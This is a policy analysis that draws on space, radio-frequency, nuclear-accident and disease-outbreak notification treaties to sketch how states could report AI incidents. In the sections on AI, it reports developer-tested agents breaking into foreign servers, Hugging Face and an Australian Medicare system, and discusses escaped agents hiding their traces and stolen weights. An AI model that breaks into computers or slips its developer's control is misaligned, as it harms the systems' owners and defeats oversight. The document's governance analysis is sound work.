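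China's choice of Article V is odd because the article calls for immediate information, and China sent its note five months after the first encounter. Listner suspects that China wanted a diplomatic incident without setting a precedent for the right to consultation in Article IX. A simpler explanation is that the encounters were over and had involved a crew, so Article V fit better than Article IX's clause about planned activities. China could still have requested consultation about SpaceX's future operations near its station, but it did not.

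The United States replied on 28 January 2022 that it would have notified "the designated Chinese point of contact" directly if there had been a significant probability of collision (Breaking Defense, 2022). It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to raise the incidents before the note. China's foreign ministry responded in February that Chinese officials had sent several emails and received no reply.

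The UN could not settle who was right because its space office has no official role in mediating such disputes (SpaceWatch.Global, 2022). The two governments had a point of contact but disagreed about when to use it. One side moved its station to avoid a collision risk that the other considered below the threshold for an alert.

### Radio frequencies: one satellite from filing to registration

Radio law uses the term "harmful interference" more precisely. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, needed the term because two transmitters on the same frequency can disrupt each other's signals. *The Conceptual and Categorical Framework of International Space Law* (Soroka, 2026) cites historical research showing that the phrase entered the radio regulations after the Second World War, while earlier conventions used only "interference".

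The ITU defines interference as harmful if it endangers a radio navigation service or another safety service, or if it "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service that operates within the rules. Engineers can measure most of this, so an argument about harm can start from shared figures.

Suppose a British company wants to broadcast television from a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator. The company cannot apply to the ITU directly, so it applies to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which sends a request for coordination to the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau in Geneva. The request gives the satellite's planned position, frequencies, power and coverage. The date on which the Bureau receives it fixes the satellite's place in the queue and starts the seven-year period for bringing its frequencies into use.

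The Bureau checks that the international rules allow such a service on those frequencies. It then identifies the satellites that the new one might disturb, including those ahead of it in the queue as well as those already in service, and publishes the result. One standard test for geostationary satellites is whether the new satellite would raise the noise in another satellite's link by more than 6 per cent. In several frequency bands, the test is whether the two satellites would be within a few degrees of each other. A government that thinks the Bureau has overlooked it has four months to say so.

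If the calculation picks out a French satellite nearby, British and French engineers negotiate. The British operator may lower its power, reshape its beam or give up some frequencies. If France does not answer even after a reminder from the Bureau, the rules treat it as having agreed not to complain about interference from the new satellite. If the talks fail, Britain may still be able to register the frequencies, but it must act at once if its satellite causes harmful interference to the French one.

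Ofcom then notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies. The Bureau examines them and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register, after which other states must respect them. The company has to put a working satellite in the position before the seven years run out and keep it there for 90 days, or the claim lapses.

States use the radio rules far more than Article IX, mainly because filing benefits them. An early filing gives a satellite priority over later ones, and registration protects its signals. Investors would hesitate to pay for a satellite without that protection. A state that consults under Article IX instead faces delay and unwelcome questions. The radio rules also have a numerical trigger and a permanent office that moves each case along, and a government that ignores a request faces consequences.

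The rewards have also attracted abuse. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions that it hoped to lease. The ITU later began charging for filings and requiring evidence that a satellite was under construction. The ITU cannot punish a state that interferes on purpose, so in 2024 its Radio Regulations Board could only ask Russia to stop disrupting European satellites.

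The ITU's constitution leaves member states free to run their military radio installations, although they should prevent harmful interference as far as possible. Governments often file for military satellites anyway, because those satellites also need clear frequencies. The national security exemption weakens the system less where the military benefits from taking part.

### Satellites that steer themselves

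Most operational satellites that can manoeuvre receive warnings of possible collisions from the ground, and some now respond automatically. In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) reports that SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of autonomous avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. He argues that Article IX assumes operators have time to talk, which automated systems do not give them.

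His main example is less clear-cut. In 2021 a Starlink satellite and one owned by the British company OneWeb came close to each other. OneWeb said that the two companies were in touch and that SpaceX switched off its satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer past safely. SpaceX denied that it was a near miss. The operators had time to talk, and the danger was that both satellites might move at once. The number of encounters is probably a bigger obstacle than speed, because diplomats cannot discuss tens of thousands of manoeuvres.

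Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty covers planned activities, and a company plans a whole fleet of satellites, including the rules its software follows. A government could consult about those rules before it licensed the fleet. The talks could cover the collision risk at which a satellite moves, which of two satellites gives way, and how each operator learns what the other intends. NASA and SpaceX signed an agreement of this kind in March 2021. Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft hold their course, so that the two do not move into each other's path. China and the United States had no such agreement when their spacecraft came close to each other that summer.

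Ormsbee proposes that the United States set standards for communication between automated systems and enforce them through the licences it already requires for launches and radio frequencies. He also wants a new definition of harmful interference that accounts for how these systems affect one another, and rules on who is responsible for automated decisions. The licensing proposal seems the most practical, because it needs no new treaty and companies cannot operate without a licence.

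Consultation in advance would not cover a malfunction. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) imagine a satellite whose faulty AI misjudges the path of a piece of debris, so the satellite dodges unnecessarily and hits another one. Nobody planned this or had reason to expect it, so Article IX would not have required consultation. The victim's state could claim compensation under the 1972 Liability Convention, but for damage in space it has to prove fault, which is difficult when nobody can reconstruct why the AI moved the satellite.

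Bratu and Azcárate Ortega find no binding rules written specifically for AI in space and consider amending the Outer Space Treaty politically difficult. They suggest governments start with national rules, unilateral declarations and shared best practices. For collision avoidance, a common rule on who gives way would help even without a treaty, since operators on both sides want to keep their satellites.

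### Could a similar clause cover AI in general?

An AI version of Article IX would require a state to consult before it, or a company in its territory, did anything with AI that could interfere with activities in other countries. It would need to define interference. If the definition were broad enough to include lost jobs, distorted public debate or large volumes of machine-written text, nearly every widely used AI product would require consultation. Governments would probably ignore such a clause, as they have ignored Article IX.

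The ITU definition is a better starting point. Applied to AI, it would cover a system that endangers a safety service in another country, such as a hospital network or a power grid, or that seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts another service there. It would cover an agent that overloaded a payment system, but not the Medicare breach, which did not disrupt the portal. To cover the breach, the definition would have to add unauthorised access, which a computer's owner can usually establish by checking its records.

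Someone must also have reason to believe that interference could happen. Before its test in June 2026, OpenAI could have said that it did not expect its model to break into a foreign server. It could hardly have said this about a similar test after July, by which time its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A clause that depends on each developer's own expectations would reward developers for not looking for risks. Drafters could avoid this by listing facts that a developer knows before a test starts. The clause might cover a test if the agent can reach the open internet, the developer has switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the model has already shown that it can break into computers.

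States would also have to adopt a rule like Article VI, which makes the government responsible for its companies and obliges it to supervise them. Without one, a state would have to consult other states about tests it had never heard of. Licensing made this rule workable in space because a company can hardly launch a satellite without its government's knowledge, but a company could run an AI test without telling its government.

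A state would find it harder to know whom to consult about an AI agent than about a satellite. Britain can work out that its satellite may disturb a French one, but an agent on the open internet could affect almost any country. A state could notify every other state's point of contact, but Australia would have learned little from hearing that an American company was testing agents that month.

Governments could instead agree in advance on technical limits, as they do in the radio rules. For example, the limits might require developers to run the riskiest tests on closed networks, or to let agents reach only servers whose owners have consented. Governments would then need to consult only when a developer wanted to exceed the limits. Officials would handle fewer and more specific cases, although each government would still have to check that its own companies respected the limits.

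A registry of AI systems would face difficulties that the registry of space objects does not. Outsiders can find a satellite that a state has left out, because it is a single object and its launch is visible from far away, but they have no similar way to count the copies of a model. A registry could realistically cover the most capable models of a small number of developers, or the agents that those developers release onto the internet. Proposals to declare large training runs would register the computation that produces a model.

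The Registration Convention's rule on identification may carry over best to AI. A country that finds an unknown agent in its computers wants to know who runs it. Developers could give their agents a registered digital signature. States with strong technical agencies could help others trace agents without one, as states with radars must help identify unknown space objects. But a victim would have to notice the agent first, which Services Australia did not do.

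Developers would also want something in return for registering. Banks and government portals might admit only registered agents, which would make registration valuable in the way a protected frequency is. Criminals would still have no reason to register a stolen model, so the registry would mostly help trace agents with careless operators.

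## Nuclear accidents: the 1986 Early Notification Convention

The Outer Space Treaty requires emergency warnings only about dangers to astronauts, but nuclear law has a separate treaty for warning other countries of an accident, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It has 136 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Governments wrote it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, which makes it an attractive model for AI. But detectors abroad can pick up a radioactive release that a government conceals, and there is no close equivalent for detecting a concealed AI accident.

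### Chernobyl and the five months that followed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned no other country. Two days later, radiation monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power plant, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected contamination on employees as they left. The employees had picked it up outdoors, and the plant's own reactors showed nothing abnormal.

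The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Swedish scientists traced the source. The country's defence research institute ran a network of air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests. When the institute heard about Forsmark at 12.15 p.m., it analysed a filter from Stockholm, and the proportions of different radioactive substances showed that there had been a reactor accident somewhere. Weather data showed that the air had come over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

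Sweden's embassy in Moscow then told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened. They denied it, according to a Swedish meteorologist's recollections in the Kyiv Post, and a second approach that afternoon also brought no confirmation. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. A White House spokesman said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported.

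On 5 May, the leaders of seven industrial nations, meeting in Tokyo, criticised the Soviet Union for failing to provide prompt information. Their *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986) called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents "with the least possible delay". It was circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The leaders also had an interest in protecting the nuclear industry. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Japan's secret plan for the summit paired an international system for sharing accident information with "reaffirming the necessity" of nuclear power.

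The drafters could work quickly because they started from the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), a non-binding text that Soviet experts had helped to write and that already covered cross-border releases. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on a draft convention, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's members adopted it by consensus on 26 September. It needed the consent of only three states, so it entered into force a month later.

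Governments agreed on a treaty quickly partly because they left out what they could not agree on. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the conference turned down proposals to cover nuclear weapons and to make smaller accidents reportable. The Netherlands, for example, wanted states to voluntarily report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

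It is unclear whether the convention would have changed Soviet behaviour in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said notification was delayed because officials did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that the contamination would cross the border. If he was right, a legal duty to notify would have helped only by making officials investigate more thoroughly. If they knew and kept quiet, the duty would at least have put the Soviet Union in breach.

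### What a state must report, and to whom

Article 1 of the convention sets several conditions for the duty to notify (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a nuclear reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must escape or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article doesn't define that significance by a radiation level, so the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it matters to its neighbours.

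The Austrian lawyer Berthold Moser, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 44* (1989), pointed out that the duty to notify applies only if a release is at least probable and could possibly cross a border. He added that the duty falls on the state whether the operator is a government body or a private company. If a privately owned ship carrying nuclear fuel has an accident, the country of registration must give notice, wherever the ship is.

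The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may physically affect, but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The first notice covers the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state must then promptly send fuller information, including the cause, the amount and composition of the release, weather forecasts, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It need only provide information "then available", but must add to it as the emergency develops. It may send information in confidence. If an affected state asks for more information or for consultations, the notifying state must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

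Each government must name a point of contact that is available at all hours. The IAEA keeps the list of contacts and passes on each notification to other states and relevant organisations. Since 2011 contact points have posted their notices and updates on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The agency runs regular drills to test whether contact points respond. After Fukushima, the agency's member states also asked it to analyse an emergency and forecast how it might develop.

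Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents but does not require it. These include accidents with nuclear weapons, and Moser regretted that the convention has no binding rule for them. He reads Article 1 as covering military reactors, because its list of facilities does not distinguish between civil and military use. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China promised in 1986 to report weapons accidents that could affect other countries. India complained that the convention had "serious and inherent defects" but joined because of that promise, according to the page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected that governments should report every accident, including those with only domestic effects.

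A state that thinks another has broken the convention can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks don't settle it within a year. But states may opt out of this procedure, and the United States, Russia, China, France and India have done so. The convention has no other means of enforcement.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The government declared a nuclear emergency that evening, and its nuclear regulator alerted the IAEA within hours of the earthquake. Japan had good reason to notify the IAEA quickly, since television was already showing the disaster to the world.

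Later information came more slowly. Within days Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general and a former Japanese diplomat, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo to press for them. The plant's operator did not confirm until May that the fuel in three reactors had melted. On 4 April it began pumping about 10,000 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea protested that Japan had not warned it properly. Japan had sent its message to foreign embassies at about the time the pumping began.

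Other governments also had information from outside Japan. An international organisation's monitoring stations, which it runs to detect nuclear tests, tracked the radioactive material across the Pacific to the west coast of the United States within a week of the earthquake. These measurements could show what had reached other countries, but everyone still depended on Japan for information about the state of the reactors.

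### The ruthenium cloud of 2017 and the Nyonoksa explosion of 2019

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in reactor fuel. A damaged reactor would have released many other radioactive substances too, but the stations found almost none, so specialists suspected a plant that handles spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. The IAEA asked governments for their measurements and whether they knew of any event that could explain them, but no government acknowledged a release.

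In November the French radiation protection institute IRSN combined the measurements with weather data and placed the likely source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service confirmed very high readings near Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs Mayak, denied that the ruthenium came from there. In 2019 a large group of mostly European scientists concluded from more than 1,300 measurements that Mayak was the most likely source, but Russia did not accept this.

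Russia may not have broken the convention by staying silent. IRSN judged the levels in Europe harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. But IRSN estimated that a release of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. The threshold the Netherlands proposed in 1986 would therefore probably have covered the release, if governments had made that threshold binding.

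On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five Rosatom employees. Radiation levels rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, whose administration announced the rise online and then deleted the announcement. Rosatom said its staff had been working on a radioactive power source for a rocket engine. American officials linked the explosion to a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia published no notification under the convention.

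Whether Russia owed a notification depends on facts that only Russia has. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so the explosion of a missile's reactor could come under Article 1 if the release might have mattered to another country. A radioactive power source for a rocket engine does not clearly fit the article's list of facilities and activities. Norway found only tiny traces of radioactive iodine in its air and could not tie them to the explosion.

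Within days, several Russian stations in the test-ban monitoring network stopped sending data. When asked, Russia said that sending it was voluntary. Monitoring from outside is weaker when the nearest instruments belong to the state withholding information. In 2017, by contrast, so many countries had detectors that no single government could have hidden the cloud. European governments also learned from those measurements that their people were safe, which was the main thing they needed to know.

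### An escaped agent and stolen weights under the same rule

The nearest AI equivalent of a reactor accident is an agent that escapes its developer's control and acts on computers in other countries. It leaves traces only on the machines it uses and in the records of the companies that run them, so a third country has nothing like drifting fallout to sample. Australia might never have known of the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

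Governments could build a partial substitute for the Swedish air samplers by running decoy servers that attract intruders or asking cloud providers to report suspicious traffic. This would catch careless agents, but tracing them would be harder than tracing the fallout. Sweden could tell from the mix of radioactive substances in its filter that the source was a reactor, and from the wind where to look. An agent's commands may look like a human hacker's, and it can work through rented or hijacked computers in several countries. Governments may learn who developed it only if the developer checks its own logs.

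Stolen model weights are even harder to detect from abroad. The thief copies a file and leaves the original in place, so the only sign may be an unusual transfer out of the developer's network. Unlike a radioactive cloud, the copy does not weaken with distance or time.

The rule on who must report transfers to AI more easily. Article 1 applies to accidents involving a state or "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", which would cover an AI company without any change. The rule Moser describes for ships suggests that when an agent runs on servers abroad, the developer's home state would report. If a model's weights are stolen, the state where the thief runs the model has more control over the danger, but it may not know about the copy, or may have ordered the theft. The developer's state would have to report the theft, since it is the most likely to find out.

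Governments learn about nuclear plants through licensing, as they do about satellites, and nuclear regulators expect to be told of an accident at once. Soviet officials in Moscow knew of the Chernobyl explosion long before they told anyone abroad. An AI treaty modelled on Article 1 of the Convention would also need a domestic reporting rule, so that governments learn of accidents in the first place.

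The convention's condition that an accident be significant for another state would also need rewriting for AI. Experts can compare a radiation forecast with dose limits, but governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous an escaped AI agent is. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* avoids this problem by listing events that justify escalating at once, including the theft of weights, a developer's loss of control over a system, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can establish a theft or a loss of control from its own records. The proposal resembles the convention's treatment of a release that is only "likely to occur", but it leaves the reporting state less room to decide that an incident doesn't matter to its neighbours.

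### The convention as a model for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led international body, cites the convention among the IAEA's instruments. It argues that the agency's mix of inspections, assistance and rules has built trust, and that its methods for checking compliance and preparing for emergencies could inform AI governance. But this comparison combines arrangements that work separately. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The notification convention gives the agency no right to enter a site after an accident or to investigate a suspected one, so in 2017 it could only ask for information.

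A better argument for the model is that its requirements are modest and specific. A state has to name an office that can be reached at any hour, send the facts it has, and correct them later. These rules would have suited the Medicare breach, because a government that had to report the available facts and update them later would have had no reason to wait for a complete account. Sending the notice through a central body would also help a government that cannot work out which countries to warn, though no international body yet does this for AI.

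The IAEA had published its guidelines more than a year before Chernobyl, so the negotiators of the 1986 convention began with definitions and lists of data that experts had already discussed. Governments that want an AI convention could write similar guidelines now, even if few would accept them as binding before a serious accident.

The main objection is that the convention requires a state to report an accident only if the state itself decides that it matters abroad, and does little to a state that decides wrongly. Foreign radiation detectors partly make up for this in nuclear accidents. An AI treaty with the same text would not have that backup, and rival governments would have more to hide, since a report of an escaped AI agent may reveal how capable the model is. The convention's confidentiality clause offers some protection, but a government may not want its rival to know even in confidence.

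Another objection is that notice comes too late to prevent anything. According to the IAEA's record, a delegate at the 1986 session made this point and called prevention "even more decisive". The objection is stronger for stolen model weights, which nobody can recall, than for an escaped AI agent, which a warned victim may still be able to shut out.

The lesser-known Article 8 may suit AI best. It covers a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a state with an active nuclear programme that has not joined the convention. If the country asks, the IAEA must study whether a suitable radiation monitoring system is feasible. Most countries are in a similar position with AI, since they have no frontier developers and cannot be sure that the states that do will warn them. An international body could help them keep better records of activity on government networks and recognise AI agents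 at work, so that they depend less on foreign governments to tell them.

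## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

Foreign radiation detectors can reveal a nuclear accident that a government conceals, but no instrument does the same for a new disease, which may spread for weeks before anyone recognises it. The International Health Regulations are binding rules on outbreaks that could cross borders, adopted by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. They require governments to notify WHO and also give it ways to learn of outbreaks from other sources.

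The regulations took this form because of SARS, a severe lung disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002. The older rules required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover a new disease. China sent WHO its first official report in February 2003, after rumours had spread online. The virus infected more than 8,000 people in about thirty countries and killed almost 800 of them. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007.

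### From a local clinic to WHO

Each state names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Local health workers must be able to notice more illness or death than usual and report it to higher authorities, and national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If an event meets the test in Annex 2 of the regulations, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending the information it has, such as case numbers, laboratory results and control measures. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text.

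The 24-hour limit for notification runs from the assessment, not from the first case, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak is not yet late in reporting it. According to WHO's (2023) compilation of proposals, the United States, India and Russia were among the states that wanted to add a 48-hour limit for the assessment to the duty to notify itself. The version states adopted in 2024 leaves the 48 hours in an annex, as a capacity each state must develop.

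National offices add their own steps. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point needs the health ministry's approval before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a listed disease. It may talk to WHO earlier if doctors strongly suspect the disease but have no laboratory result.

Annex 2 sorts events into three groups. States must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, states must assess the event using four questions. They must do the same for any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause.

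A state must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. Otherwise the state reassesses the event as it learns more, and should keep WHO informed in the meantime. The risk of travel or trade restrictions counts toward the duty to notify, but it also gives a government a motive to hide the outbreak.

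The test covers more than infections. By December 2011, WHO had used a secure website to post 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half involved influenza, but the list also included a contaminated blood thinner and an oil spill. The regulations apply "irrespective of origin or source", so a state would have to report an outbreak caused by a pathogen made with the help of AI, even if nobody knew AI was involved.

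### An unknown illness in Mongbwalu

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a health district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO (2026) reports that people had died, including four health workers within four days. Nobody had yet identified the disease, so the event belonged to the third group. Officials could answer the questions as follows.

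| Annex 2 question | Answer on 5 May 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes | High mortality, and cases among health staff, which the annex gives as a sign of serious impact |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Unknown cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Probably | The province, Ituri, borders Uganda and South Sudan |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | Other countries have closed borders over similar illnesses |

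Ten days before the laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola of the rare Bundibugyo type, the first two answers were already enough to require notice. Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May. By 22 May WHO had issued recommendations to other countries, which it may do only after its Director-General determines that there is an international emergency.

Early warning had failed long before the questions applied. The Congolese Red Cross reported fear in the district since 30 March after a series of deaths, according to DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that WHO now dates the start of the outbreak to February.

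allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) describes what went wrong. The rapid test that Congolese clinics use detects the common Zaire strain but not Bundibugyo, so the first samples came back negative and the doubt this created slowed the alert. Samples collected on 3 and 7 May did not reach Kinshasa until 14 May. The health minister said that many residents had taken the illness for a mystical one and had not raised the alarm. Oxfam blamed aid cuts for weakening surveillance.

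By 6 October Congo had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). These figures cannot show how many people an earlier alert would have saved, but published accounts suggest that officials did not yet know about the outbreak, rather than that the government concealed it.

### Unofficial reports and the demand for an answer

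Two provisions make WHO less dependent on governments being open about outbreaks. Article 9 allows it to use reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors or online networks that collect news of outbreaks, but it must first assess them and ask the state concerned to verify them. Article 10 then requires the state to send an initial reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours.

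WHO also offers to help assess the risk. If the state refuses, WHO "should" (before the 2024 amendments, "may") share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. WHO can also learn of a hidden outbreak from other governments, because a state that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, must as far as practicable tell WHO within 24 hours.

COVID-19 tested both provisions. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. WHO's first public timeline did not make clear that its own staff had found the statement, and many readers took it to mean that China had notified WHO.

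People still dispute what Chinese officials knew in December and how much they withheld in January. China says it reported promptly, but its authorities released the virus's genome only after a team in Shanghai published it without permission on 11 January, and they did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. The rule on unofficial reports worked, in that WHO learned of the outbreak without a notification. China replied when WHO asked for verification, but WHO could not make it give a complete answer.

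An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO in 2021 thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also criticised the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen, and even prompt notice does little when governments delay like this.

### How long warnings take

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks that WHO had reported publicly. Half took more than 20 days to discover. The median time was 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to WHO's own report.

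Outbreaks were discovered faster after the new regulations took effect in June 2007. But when the researchers repeated the comparison using other years as the dividing line, the improvement was largest around 2005, so the new rules may not have caused it. The time to public communication did not change significantly. In the least democratic quarter of cases, the median time was 10 days to discovery and more than 32 days to public communication, compared with 17 and 23 days in the most democratic quarter. This could mean that less democratic governments kept outbreaks quiet, but the estimates are imprecise, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across political systems.

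Studies that follow official notice more closely find that most of the time passes before officials know of an outbreak:

- *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. Median detection took eight or nine days, depending on national income, and notification two or three. Many dates were missing, and only 184 outbreaks had a usable detection time.
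- *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* examined 41 events in five countries against a target of one day for notification. Nine of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola, met it.
- In fragile states, *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* found a median of 29 days from onset to detection, though only 16 outbreaks had the necessary dates.

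These results support an analysis from 2006, when the regulations were new. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted that local and regional offices would cause more delay than the national office that writes to WHO. But none of these studies can measure concealment well, because an outbreak that a government hides successfully never enters the data.

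The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, showed that WHO can also be slow to act on a notification. The first known patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and Guinea notified WHO in March 2014. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when the disease had reached four countries. A panel that WHO commissioned called the delay unjustifiable.

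### Travel and trade bans after an honest report

Governments are reluctant to report outbreaks because they can lose trade and visitors, sometimes within days. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report it, and the prospect of trade and travel bans weakens that willingness. Better laboratories do not help when a government has detected an outbreak but is afraid to report it.

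South Africa's experience in November 2021 is the clearest recent case of a country facing travel bans after reporting a disease threat. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government announced the finding on 25 November. Within days Britain, the European Union's members, the United States and others had stopped most travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Omicron was already in Europe by then, but South Africa faced the bans because it had looked harder for new variants.

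The regulations try to discourage states from restricting travel or trade more than WHO recommends. A state that does so and causes significant disruption must explain its health reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. WHO cannot impose a penalty, and many governments ignore the rule. The panel that reviewed the West African Ebola epidemic found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had introduced travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for.

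Research on the effect of bans is mostly indirect, because nobody can count the reports that governments decided not to send. Economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan modelled the decision in 2011 and found that sanctions do not always discourage reporting. If countries also restrict travel from places they suspect of hiding an outbreak, governments can face restrictions even if they stay silent, so they have less reason to avoid an honest report. The model also implies that better detection may not lead to more reports, since a more reliable report can bring harsher sanctions. It describes incentives and does not show how often governments behave this way.

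### The 2024 amendments and the states outside them

WHO's members adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Annex 2 now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that countries must assess using its questions, a clear reference to the Wuhan outbreak. The Director-General can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting society, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments also cover access to medicines and vaccines, but they left the 24-hour rule unchanged.

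Amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The 2024 amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025). The timetable was a year longer for Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier amendment shortening it. Italy and Israel were among the states that rejected the 2024 amendments.

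The United States rejected the changes to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). It objected that they were vague and threatened its sovereignty. Yet the American government had started the process of changing the regulations and had wanted tighter deadlines for reporting (Burci, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026).

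The rejection by itself changed little about what the United States must report, because the older version of the regulations has the same duty to notify. The US departure from WHO in January 2026 matters more. A state outside WHO can become a party to the regulations by notifying WHO that it accepts them, but the regulations do not make clear the status of a party that leaves WHO. Other governments can now be less certain of learning about an American outbreak through WHO.

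### Adapting the design to AI

Annex 2 could be adapted into a workable trigger for reporting AI incidents. States could be required always to give notice of the events already proposed for immediate escalation, such as the theft of a model's weights. For other events, officials could ask whether the harm is or could be serious, whether the system's behaviour is unexpected, whether it could affect computers or people abroad, and whether other governments are likely to block the system. If the answer to any two of these questions was yes, the state would have to give notice. It could not then excuse silence just because the damage so far was small, as it could under the "significant harm" standard of the International Law Commission's articles.

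Once agents have broken into foreign computers many times, officials answering the second question may stop calling such break-ins unexpected, so repeated kinds of incident should move to the list. The questions also fail if no one has the facts needed to answer them, a problem that came up in the stress test of AI escalation criteria too.

The deadline should also change to start when the company discovers the incident, rather than when a government assesses it. If it started with a government's assessment, no deadline would have applied to the Medicare breach, which American officials are not known to have assessed. If there had been a focal point in Canberra, OpenAI would not have had to write to a public inbox.

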